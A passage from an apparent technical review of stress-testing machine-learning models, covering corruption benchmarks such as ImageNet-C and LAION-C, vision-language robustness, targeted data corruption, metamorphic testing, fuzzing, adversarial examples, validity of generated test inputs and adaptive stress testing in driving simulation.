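| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that mCE had improved mostly because overall accuracy had. That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points, which penalizes accurate models because they have more accuracy to lose. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images correctly and 11.4% of those with Gaussian noise, so it keeps about 20% of its correct answers. ResNet-50 drops from 76% to 29%, so it keeps about 38%. Measured this way, ResNet-50 is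 clearly more robust to noise.

Some later networks improved on both scores. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy on clean images would pick the worse model for bad conditions.

Testing on many corruptions also reveals fixes that help with one and harm others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich filtered noise from images before passing them to ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. They had more success with a method from speech recognition, in which engineers standardise the statistics of incoming sound so that a recording from a noisy street resembles one from a quiet room. Evening out the contrast of photographs in a similar way, and briefly retraining the network on the results, lowered the mCE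 to 74.5.

A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures whether a model's answer stays the same as a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time as an object slowly changed size. A training technique called batch normalisation made one network more accurate on corrupted images but less stable, so an improvement in one quality does not guarantee an improvement in the other.

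### Training runs that differ only in the seed

Each row of such a table usually describes one trained copy of a model. To measure how much copies can differ, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on the most severely pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on clean images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The limited number of test images can't explain the variation on pixelated images, since 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

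A copy's score on clean images gave little or no indication of how well it would do on corrupted ones. Scores on different corruptions were only weakly related, so a copy that handled pixelation well did not necessarily handle low contrast well. Copies of a much larger model, first trained on about 300 million images, were more accurate throughout, but their scores still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points on clean images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

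D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many different solutions do equally well on the training data and the ordinary test. They illustrate it with a standard epidemic model in which each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at the predicted peak is 30% with the first pair and 4.5% with the second. A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so its training data leave far more such choices open, and the seed helps decide them.

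The effect also occurs without artificial corruption. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUC varied more on these images than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) was unlikely to explain the difference. Two copies predicted probabilities about equally accurately for the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in accuracy for the fifth. A similar test on skin photographs gave weaker evidence. Accuracy for one skin type varied between copies more than chance would readily explain, but the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

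A published result may not apply to another copy of the same design, even one trained on the same data, so a tester has to run the stress test on the exact copy that will go into use. When two models differ by a couple of points on a single corruption, the difference could come from the random seed alone.

### Why the benchmark aged

ImageNet-C tested generalisation because the networks of 2019 had trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, which included few images like the corrupted ones. Many later models trained on hundreds of millions of web images, including blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good score on ImageNet-C may now show only that a model trained on similar images.

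They offer three pieces of evidence. First, they searched LAION, a large web collection used for training, for the names of the corruptions and easily found matching pictures. Second, modern models do well on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad categories, where average accuracy stays near or above 60% even at the highest severities. Third, they measured the distance between ImageNet-C and LAION using FID, which compares two image collections by the features that a vision model extracts from them. The distance was about 40, compared with about 70 for their own new test. High accuracy is the weakest evidence, because a model may do well on a corruption that is new to it. The search results show directly that LAION contains such images, but not how many.

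Whether this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A model that recognises pedestrians in fog because it trained on thousands of foggy photographs is useful in fog, but its score there is poor evidence of how it will handle a condition that was not in its training data.

### Distortions made to be unfamiliar

To test generalisation again, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. Mosaic rebuilds the image from small tiles, each a different picture similar in colour to the part it replaces. Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates its colours, and Vertical Lines redraws it as bent vertical strokes. Geometric Shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars, and Stickers covers it with patches from other images. Luminance Checkerboard alternately brightens and darkens the squares of a grid. They applied each distortion at five intensities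 to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, such as bird, chair and boat, producing more than 130,000 test images.

The researchers tested 58 models and 19 people. In each trial, a participant in a dark room saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants earned a bonus for good performance. Over 11,400 trials, the best models matched the best people on the Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. However, people did better than every model on the strongest Vertical Lines. Older networks such as ResNet were far behind people on the first three distortions.

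The comparison uses the best model and the best person for each distortion and intensity, so it shows what is possible rather than how a given model compares with an ordinary observer. People and models also made different mistakes. Their agreement on which images they got wrong scored between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means failing on exactly the same images. A person who checks a model's work by eye may therefore catch some of its errors, but can't assume that the model gets easy-looking images right.

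The tests would be unfair if the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To check this, Li and colleagues retrained one large model on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. So most of the images still contain enough information for a machine to classify them, though the researchers think the retrained model probably relied on cues that people wouldn't use.

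Making test images unfamiliar also makes them less realistic. No road camera will record a pedestrian rebuilt from tiny pictures of other things, so a failure on Mosaic is not by itself a reason to keep the camera off the road. Li and colleagues present the test as a proxy for unforeseen conditions, which assumes that a model that copes with one unfamiliar distortion will also cope with others. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because the retrained model's accuracy before retraining ranged from 24.6% on Stickers to 88.2% on Luminance Checkerboard. The more a distortion resembles conditions of use, the more likely it is to have appeared in a web-trained model's training data, so no single set of images is ideal for testing both generalisation and performance in expected conditions.

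### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and a question as input and produce a text answer. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them, all with publicly available weights and between 4 and 30 billion parameters. It applied 42 alterations to the pictures at three severities each, and seven more that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in all. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests visual perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder, university-style questions. The main results cover nine of the models.

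Most mild alterations did little harm, but a few did a lot. Glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass would, lowered MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points at its lowest severity. A severe change in brightness lowered them by only 1.6 points, although it looks much worse to a person. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resizing that leaves artefacts in the picture and from elastic stretching. Saxena and colleagues suggest that this is because these models cut a picture into small patches, and stretching and resizing disturb the pattern inside each patch, whereas a change in brightness leaves it intact. They didn't test this explanation directly.

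Comparing mild blur with severe brightness partly reflects how the designers chose the labels, since "low" for one alteration need not be equivalent to "low" for another. More surprisingly, glass blur did the most damage at its lowest severity and the least at its highest. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports similar reversals on GQA, another set of questions about images. One model's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.5% as overexposure increased from the first severity to the third. A tester who checks only the highest severity could therefore miss the worst failures.

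Some reversals may be due to chance. Saxena and colleagues used 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, and an accuracy of 35% on that many questions has a standard error of about 2 points. They fixed the random seed of each alteration, but that doesn't remove this error. The 8-point loss from glass blur on MMBench, averaged over nine models and 869 questions, is much too large to dismiss as chance.

Some of the seven on-off alterations can change the right answer to a question, so part of the resulting drop in scores may not reflect model failures. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. But mirroring a picture changes the right answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the right answer to a question about colour. The model may then be marked wrong for describing the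 altered picture correctly.

A model can also seem robust because it isn't using the picture. Saxena and colleagues measured each model's visual gain, its accuracy with the pictures minus its accuracy without them, and divided the accuracy lost to each alteration by that gain. The average gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on MMBench and 5.5 on MMMU-Pro, but it removed only about 17% of the visual gain on MMBench, compared with about 45% on MMMU-Pro.

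Qwen3-VL-4B, the smallest of the Qwen models, had the best result on MMMU-Pro by this relative measure, because its accuracy didn't fall on average when the pictures were corrupted. But it answered only 31.5% of the questions correctly with clean pictures, 7 percentage points more than with no pictures. On the mCE, which counts total errors, it came sixth of the nine models. A corruption score for a model of this kind means little without its accuracy with clean pictures and with none.

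Results for larger and more recent models are mixed. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) added noise to the MMMU-Pro pictures given to GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model. It found no detectable loss of accuracy at noise levels up to 0.10. At 0.25, in a smaller comparison, accuracy fell by 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 10.6). If the pictures add as little to GLM-5.3's score as they do to the smaller models' scores, that loss could be a large part of what they add.

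Degraded medical images remain a problem even for strong commercial models. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on such images and found some fragility in every ability it measured. *BRUCE* (2026), which corrupts scientific images by increasing amounts, found that the results depended heavily on the set of questions. Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the questions right on one multiple-choice chemistry set, even with clean images. *BRUCE* attributes this to the difficulty of the questions, but guessing should have produced some correct answers, so a fault in how the test posed the questions or read the replies seems more likely. In either case, this set can't be used to measure how corruption affects the model, because the model already scored zero on clean images.

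### Errors that follow a pattern

Tables of data, such as medical records and loan applications, can also be corrupted, usually by missing values and wrong labels. Many tests delete values at random, but real gaps are seldom random. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 398 public census tables and found that, for 91% of the columns with gaps, the other columns accurately predicted which values were missing.

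Their system, SAVAGE, searches for the pattern of errors that does the most damage. Unlike the image benchmarks, it normally corrupts the training data and tests the resulting model on clean data. The search repeats three steps:

1. Choose which columns determine where errors occur, starting with single columns and adding others to the most damaging combinations.
2. For each combination, adjust the details, such as the age range affected and the share of its records to corrupt.
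3. Train the model on the corrupted data, measure its performance, and keep the worst patterns for the next round.

The user can limit how many records the search may corrupt and rule out patterns that couldn't occur.

In one experiment the model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Deleting values at random from 10% of the records left the AUC at 0.85 even in the worst of 100 attempts. Deleting values in a pattern found by SAVAGE, also from at most 10% of the records, lowered it to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In both cases, software meant to repair missing values had already processed the data. Across their experiments, Zhu and colleagues report severe damage from targeted errors in only about 5% of the data.

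Another experiment, on a model that predicted diabetes, shows why the pattern of errors matters so much. SAVAGE deleted values from the records of people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies, which distorted the model's information about who gets the disease. The model's F1 score combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. With errors in 10% of the records, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.81 under SAVAGE's pattern and to 0.88 under one that earlier researchers had designed by hand. With errors in 30%, the scores were 0.36 and 0.87.

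The hand-made patterns did not allow missingness to depend on the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues consider such dependence realistic, and a clinic might well keep poorer records for patients whose illness it didn't expect. But the search looks for the worst pattern within the user's limits, and the experiment doesn't establish how often similar patterns occur. It does show that a model that withstands random errors can still be very vulnerable to systematic ones. A hospital would therefore need to find out why its records have gaps before relying on a test with random deletions.

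### Using a corruption score

The mCE gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, however common each one is in use. ResNet-50's average error is about 32% on brightened images and 71% on images with Gaussian noise. If 90% of the images in use were brightened and the rest noisy, its error rate would be about 36%; with the proportions reversed, it would be about 67%, but the mCE would be 76.7 in both cases. A tester who knows roughly which conditions to expect can calculate a more useful average from the separate results, provided that the simulated severities resemble the real ones.

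Published comparisons disagree on whether accurate models are also robust. On ImageNet-C, models with similar clean accuracy had fairly similar corruption errors. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which vision-language models' accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. Some of the disagreement may come from different measures of robustness. Total error under corruption includes the errors a model already makes on clean images, while the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images leaves them out.

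Whether a failure counts against a model also depends on the conditions it was designed for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies five of the ImageNet-C corruptions to 2,212 simulated views of runways from a landing aircraft. The system's stated operating conditions are clear daylight without fog or rain. A failure caused by sensor noise on a clear day is therefore the detector's fault, whereas simulated fog is outside the stated conditions, and the aircraft needs a way to recognise this and ignore the detector. One of the safety monitors in the study checks only the aircraft's position and angle, so it can't detect fog or sensor noise. Another checks for unusual brightness, colour or detail in the image, but the detector may still handle an unusual image correctly.

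Toolkits now let developers run corruption tests on their own data. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) demonstrate one toolkit, NRTK, on a model that finds objects in aerial photographs. They increase an alteration step by step to see where the model is most fragile. They call field data the gold standard, but recommend synthetic tests for deciding where to focus development and add safeguards.

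## Experiments that generate or search for failing inputs

A fixed list of corruptions can reveal only the kinds of failure its designers thought to test for. To find others, testers build scenes in which they control every condition, or let an algorithm alter an input until the model gets it wrong. The resulting inputs are not always valid tests, so testers need to check them.

### Varying the conditions of a scene

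A renderer, the kind of program that draws scenes for video games, lets a tester change the lighting, the viewpoint or how much of a pedestrian is hidden while everything else stays the same. This is rarely possible with street photographs, because fog, poor light and empty roads tend to occur together. Statisticians call the planned variation of several conditions a designed experiment and call the conditions factors.

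Suppose a tester renders 100 scenes for each combination of fog and dusk, with one pedestrian in each, and counts how many pedestrians the camera misses:

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2 | 6 |
| Dusk | 5 | 40 |

The camera misses 2 pedestrians in clear daylight. Fog alone adds 4 misses and dusk alone adds 3, so there would be 9 misses in foggy dusk if the effects added up. There are 40, and the extra 31 are due to the combination, which statisticians call an interaction. The standard error of that figure is about 6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A tester looking at one factor at a time would find an average of 23 misses in fog against 3.5 in clear air, and 22.5 at dusk against 4 in daylight. The tester would probably conclude that the camera can't handle fog or dusk, although it copes fairly well with either one alone.

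Five factors with two settings each have 32 combinations, and ten have 1,024. Testers can save work by rendering only a selected fraction of them. With eight of the 32 combinations, a tester can still separate the effects of the individual factors from one another, but not from the effects of certain pairs of factors. Edge cases are often combinations of factors, so this method is poorly suited to finding them.

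Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, tried the approach on a model trained to name simple shapes, with two planted faults. In the training images, each shape always appeared in its own range of horizontal positions, which gave the model a shortcut, and the shapes appeared at only a few of 40 possible angles. Sarkar then ran the model on balanced images and calculated a ratio, F, for each factor: the variation in the model's error between settings of that factor, divided by the variation within them. F is close to 1 when a factor makes no difference. It was 45.9 for angle and 2.1 for horizontal position, both statistically significant, so the method detected both faults. But F was also significant for shape size, at 5.8, although Sarkar had planted no fault there. Small shapes may be harder to recognise, so a significant F doesn't necessarily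 mean that the model learned a shortcut.

Adding images aimed at the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Adding the same number of random images from the balanced set raised it to 82.4%. The diagnosis therefore explained the failures but was not needed to repair them in this case, where balanced data were available. The method tests each factor separately, so it would miss the interaction in the table above, as Sarkar acknowledges. It also depends on a renderer that can vary each factor without changing the others. When Sarkar used one in which the drawing style also changed an object's size, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6.

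The four-cell table also works for models that answer questions about pictures. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) edits the picture, rewords the question, or does both. It attributes a failure to the combination only if the model answers correctly when either change is made alone. Such a failure need not be an interaction in the stricter sense, where one change makes the other more harmful. Suppose the model scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one, and each change lowers that lead by 2. Either change alone leaves a lead of 1, but both together put the wrong answer ahead by 1. Where the models' scores were available, only 16.5% of the failures attributed to the combination went beyond what adding the separate effects predicts.

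### Comparing outputs instead of checking labels

Metamorphic testing saves the work of labelling generated images by checking a relation that must hold between a model's outputs on related inputs. If a tester adds light fog to a photograph, the model should still detect the same pedestrians. If the tester pastes in one more pedestrian, the count should rise by one. The tester can check both without knowing how many pedestrians were in the original photograph.

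A model can satisfy the relation and still be wrong on both the original input and the altered one. For example, a model that misses a child behind a van in both the clear photograph and the foggy one passes the test. Testers therefore often start from inputs that the model handles correctly, which requires labels for the originals but not for the altered versions. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early testing tool, compares several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree. If there is one right answer, at least one network must be wrong, but the tool can't detect a mistake that all of them make.

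Most such tests assume that the change doesn't affect the right answer. This is hard to guarantee for a picture and a question together, since rewording may change the question's meaning and an edit may change whether a statement about the picture is true. Duan and colleagues have a second model judge whether the original answer still applies, before it sees the tested model's answer. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, and human labels supported between 88.8% and 94.6% of those. Counting every changed answer as a failure would therefore have overstated the total considerably.

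### Fuzzing and coverage

Software engineers test ordinary programs by fuzzing, or feeding them many randomly altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the inputs that make the program run code no earlier test had reached, and alters those further. A neural network runs almost the same code for every picture, so *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage instead. This is the share of a network's neurons, its small computing units, that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary tests left much of a network unexamined. Other researchers applied neuron coverage to self-driving software in a tool called DeepTest, and *TensorFuzz* (2018) later brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks.

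For the pedestrian camera, a fuzzer would start with a queue of photographs that the camera handles correctly. It would pick one, add rain or blur, or change the brightness, and run the camera on the result. It would save the image as a failure if the camera missed the pedestrian, and return it to the queue for further changes if the image activated neurons that no earlier image had.

This makes sense only if tests that activate more neurons also find more faults, and later work gives little support for that. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports finding more failures after coverage had reached 100%. The contrast with the 10,000 digits probably comes from different networks and thresholds, so a coverage percentage means little on its own. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and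 Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found coverage-driven methods less effective than searches that use the model's gradient. However, retraining on the failures from gradient searches didn't fix the ones that coverage-driven methods had found, so the two kinds of search seem to find different faults.

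The choice of coverage measure seems to affect mainly the running time. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven measures on four sets of images. The measures led to similar coverage and similar gains from retraining, but the fastest took about two hours on average and the slowest more than two days. Comparing the measures with one another can't show whether any of them works better than altering images at random. The study also found that one older strategy for choosing the next image produced failures from only 7% of the available starting images, so a long list of failures may consist of variations on a few starting images.

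### Searching for the worst case

A tester with access to a model's internal numbers can search more efficiently. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. A gradient-based search changes every value slightly in the harmful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, without letting any value move by more than a limit ε. It tries to find the change δ that solves

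maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where L is the model's error on image x with correct answer y. If the search succeeds, x + δ is an adversarial example. A model's accuracy on such images is an estimate of its worst-case accuracy within the limit.

Such small changes are effective because they all push the model's score in the same direction. Suppose the score is a sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size w. If each value changes by ε, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about wε√n. If every change pushes the score down, the score moves by wεn, which is √n times as far, or 388 times for a colour image with 150,528 values.

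The result depends on how good the search is. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, attacked a small image classifier with a single gradient step. The classifier kept 2% of its ordinary accuracy when the gradient was computed from the classifier itself, and 68% when it was computed from a different network. A weak search can therefore make a model look robust. Even a strong search gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better one might find more errors.

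Larger models that accept both images and text have the same weakness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that attacks reduced the scores of standard models to nearly zero. Randomly transforming each image before the model processed it restored much of the performance, if the attacker hadn't planned for this. This suggests that many of these failures depend on precise pixel values that a camera would be unlikely to record by accident, so they matter most where someone might tamper with the input.

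### Synthetic patients

Testers of medical models often lack enough real cases of the condition they want to test. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects about 1 person in 2,000, and privacy rules restrict access to existing records. *SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) presents a tool that generates artificial health records for patients with rare diseases. It builds on Synthea, a program that simulates patients' lives from birth using rules for each disease, such as when symptoms begin and what a laboratory test will show. The user creates a rare variant of a common disease by shifting or widening the ranges of these values.

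Truong and Röttger's example is a variant of bronchitis that differs only slightly from the ordinary kind. By increasing the difference step by step, a tester can find the point at which a model begins to tell the two groups apart. This test is hard to run on real records, because nobody can set how much two real diseases differ. But the variant is invented, and Synthea's simulated patients have tidier histories than real patients, whose records often have gaps and misleading entries. Truong and Röttger recommend the tool for technical comparisons of algorithms, not for learning about a disease. They report no results for diagnostic models.

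The number of synthetic patients also affects the score. Suppose a model detects 99% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 1% of those without it. In a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, 99% of those it flags are ill. Among 200,000 people with a disease rate of 1 in 2,000, it flags 99 of the 100 ill people and 1,999 healthy ones, so fewer than 5% of those it flags are ill. A tester who generates extra rare cases has to correct for the higher disease rate in the test set before predicting how many false alarms a hospital would get.

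### When the test itself is wrong

A generated image can be a bad test because people can't tell what it shows, or because the label the tester expects is wrong. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often each problem occurs. They used five generators to produce images that a classifier got wrong, starting from images of the digit 5 or of pizza. A total of 220 people judged the results, two per image, and the study excluded images on which the two disagreed.

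The judges recognised 96% of the generated handwritten digits as digits and 81% of the generated house numbers as house numbers, but only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed a 5. One generator, Sinvad, produced valid house numbers 90% of the time, but only 9% of those were still 5s. The two judges agreed about 74 of its 100 images, so at most about six of its 100 supposed failures were clear mistakes by the classifier. The search favours any change that stops the classifier from outputting "5", including turning the 5 into another digit.

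Newer image generators help produce valid failing inputs for some kinds of picture. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested three types of generator with 364 human judges. The most recent type, the diffusion model, turns random noise into an image step by step. When it made small changes to pictures of pizza, 65 of the 71 images that the classifier mislabelled were valid and still showed pizza. When it made large changes to house numbers, only 4 of the 95 mislabelled images were valid and still showed the right digit.

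Invalid images are also more common among the failures than in the test set as a whole. In the evaluation of *DILLEMA* (2025), a metamorphic testing tool that uses an image generator, people checked 300 randomly chosen images and classified 99.7% correctly. Of 100 images that the tested model had misclassified, they considered only 82.7% valid. This is expected, because a picture that confuses people is likely to confuse the model too. Testers who want to know how many failures are real should therefore inspect the failures, because a random sample of the test set will overstate the share of valid images.

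One remedy is to keep generated images close to typical ones. Many generators make each picture from a list of numbers, w, and moving this list towards its average, w̄, gives a more ordinary picture. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used the formula

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

and varied ψ between 0.5 and 1. With no adjustment (ψ = 1), people accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digits. At ψ = 0.6 they accepted 20 of 25, but the accepted digits also differed less from one another. That is a real cost for testers, who are looking for unusual cases.

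Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, instead adjust a diffusion model separately for each test, steering it towards a slightly changed image that the classifier gets wrong. People judged that 79% of the resulting images still showed the right object, compared with 29% and 46% for two earlier methods. These figures are rough because the judges saw only about 20 images from the new method and even fewer from one of the earlier ones.

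Testers can also filter out bad images automatically. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a common check is to measure how far the altered image is from the original. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) show why this isn't enough in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. They altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same maximum change to any pixel value. The rose hip was still recognisable after adding noise, motion blur or stronger colours, but the fourth change turned the photograph into a picture of something else.

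Other filters check whether an image resembles the training data. Riccio and Tonella found that two of these agreed with human judges 78% of the time on average. Both accepted every image in the pizza test, including some in which people saw no real object. They also rejected almost all of one generator's black-and-white house numbers, although people could read most of them. The second error is a particular problem for stress testing, because a filter that rejects images unlike the training data removes cases that a tester may be looking for.

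*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes invalid test images with some human help. The researchers' partner company adds simulated snow to photographs of power-grid equipment taken in South Korea so that it can test its software for Canadian winters. Some of the altered images are useless because the snow hides the equipment or flakes appear where none could be. The filter combines 13 measures of similarity between the original and altered images. A person judges the images it can't classify confidently, and it learns from those judgements. Its average accuracy was 97%, and 96.7% of the images it accepted were valid.

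Even with this filter, many of the failures may be false. Suppose it accepts 1,000 images, of which 967 are valid, and the model fails on 2% of the valid images and all 33 invalid ones. The model then has about 52 failures, 33 of them caused by invalid test images. That share grows as the model fails on fewer valid images.

### Worst-case robustness and ordinary corruptions

Laugros and colleagues tested whether models that resist adversarial search are also more accurate on images with fog and blur, in which case testers could use one test for both. They trained some copies of a classifier for five groups of animals on adversarial examples, and another copy on images with ten ordinary alterations, such as noise, blur, lower contrast and rotation. They scored robustness by dividing a model's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones.

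The standard model averaged 0.85 on the ordinary alterations, and the four copies trained on adversarial examples averaged 0.84 or 0.85. The copy trained on ordinary alterations averaged 0.97 on them, but it scored 0.02, the same as the standard model, under a single-step attack that used its own gradient. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

The averages combine large gains with large losses. Training on adversarial examples raised the score for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96, and for blur from 0.78 to between 0.91 and 0.94. It lowered the score for reduced contrast from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78, and made the models worse at handling shifted images. "Independent" is therefore true of the average over these ten alterations, but a different selection could have produced a gain or a loss. Adversarial training might help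 a model that has to cope with sensor noise but harm one that has to cope with fog, which lowers contrast.

The gain in accuracy on noisy images fits Ford and colleagues' result that errors in noise are linked to nearby adversarial examples. Their formula may also explain why training on ordinary alterations gave no protection against attack, since a model that fails on one noisy image in a million can still have an error at a distance of about 0.5. The weakest attack that Laugros and colleagues used moves a standard 224-by-224 colour image a distance of about 1.9, so it would still reach well past the boundary. These experiments used small networks from before 2019, and the balance of gains and losses may differ in models trained on far more varied images.

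### What a found failure proves

A valid failure shows that the model doesn't always work in such conditions and gives developers a specific case to investigate, but it doesn't show that the whole system would fail. For example, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes cars that combine data from cameras, radar and laser sensors, so another sensor may detect a pedestrian the camera misses.

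The share of searches that find an error does not measure how often a model would fail in use. Weissl and colleagues' method produced an error in every attempt against three image classifiers. This shows that the search can find failures in each of them, but not which is the most reliable. Duan and colleagues found between 112 and 250 joint failures per 1,000 tests on several recent models, but their method had chosen which combinations to test first.

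How often a model fails in use depends on the mix of conditions it meets. Suppose that, where the pedestrian camera operates, 89% of encounters happen in clear daylight, 10% in clear dusk, 0.9% in foggy daylight and 0.1% in foggy dusk. With the miss rates in the table of fog and dusk, the camera misses about 237 pedestrians in every 10,000 encounters. Of those misses, 178 happen in clear daylight, where the camera fails 2% of the time, and only 4 happen in foggy dusk, where it fails 40% of the time. A tester searching for failures would probably have found the ones in foggy dusk first.

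## Rare events in simulated driving and flight

On the road, a model's answers affect the images it receives next, which doesn't happen in a test on photographs. If the pedestrian camera misses a child for half a second, the car brakes late and the child is closer in every later image. Testers reproduce this effect in closed-loop simulation. The simulator shows the car a scene, the car brakes or steers, the other road users respond, and the simulator works out the next scene, often ten times a second.

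In simulation, a failure is a sequence of events, and the error rate on single images is a poor guide to its probability. A car travelling at 10 metres a second, with a camera taking 10 images a second, loses a metre of braking distance for each image in which the camera misses an obstacle. Losing one metre rarely matters, but ten misses in a row take away 10 metres. If the camera misses 1 image in 100 and the misses are independent, the probability of missing any given ten images in a row is one in 10²⁰. If patches of fog instead cause misses in blocks of ten, at the same error rate, a block begins about once every 100 seconds.

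### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat whatever is random in the environment as the moves of an opponent, and call these moves disturbances. The method works as follows:

1. The tester lists the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading, and assigns them probabilities based on data or expert judgement.
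2. At each time step a search algorithm picks a disturbance. The simulator moves the scene forward, and the tested system responds as it normally would.
3. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred and how close the scene came to one.
4. The algorithm converts this into a reward, starts a new run and gradually learns which disturbances earn the most.

Each ordinary step scores log p, where p is the probability of the chosen disturbance (or its probability density, if it varies continuously). A run that ends in failure receives a bonus, and a run that ends without one loses points according to how far it was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable of the failing runs scores highest. For example, if a pedestrian ends up in front of the car through three slightly unusual movements, each with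 a probability of 1 in 10, the logarithms add up to −6.9. A sudden leap with a probability of 1 in 1,000, followed by two ordinary movements of 1 in 2 each, adds up to −8.3, so the first path scores higher. The bonus has to outweigh such differences, because otherwise the algorithm would score better by choosing ordinary disturbances and letting the car drive safely.

Lee and colleagues search with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. The branches of the tree are the disturbances tried so far. At each fork the algorithm follows the branch with the highest value of

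Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward of the runs through that branch, n is the number of times the algorithm has taken it, N is the number of times it has reached the fork, and c is a constant. The second term favours branches that the algorithm has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a branch, finishes the run with random disturbances and updates Q along the path. Disturbances that vary continuously offer endless new branches, so the algorithm limits their number at each fork to 0.5 × N^0.85, or about 177 after 1,000 visits.

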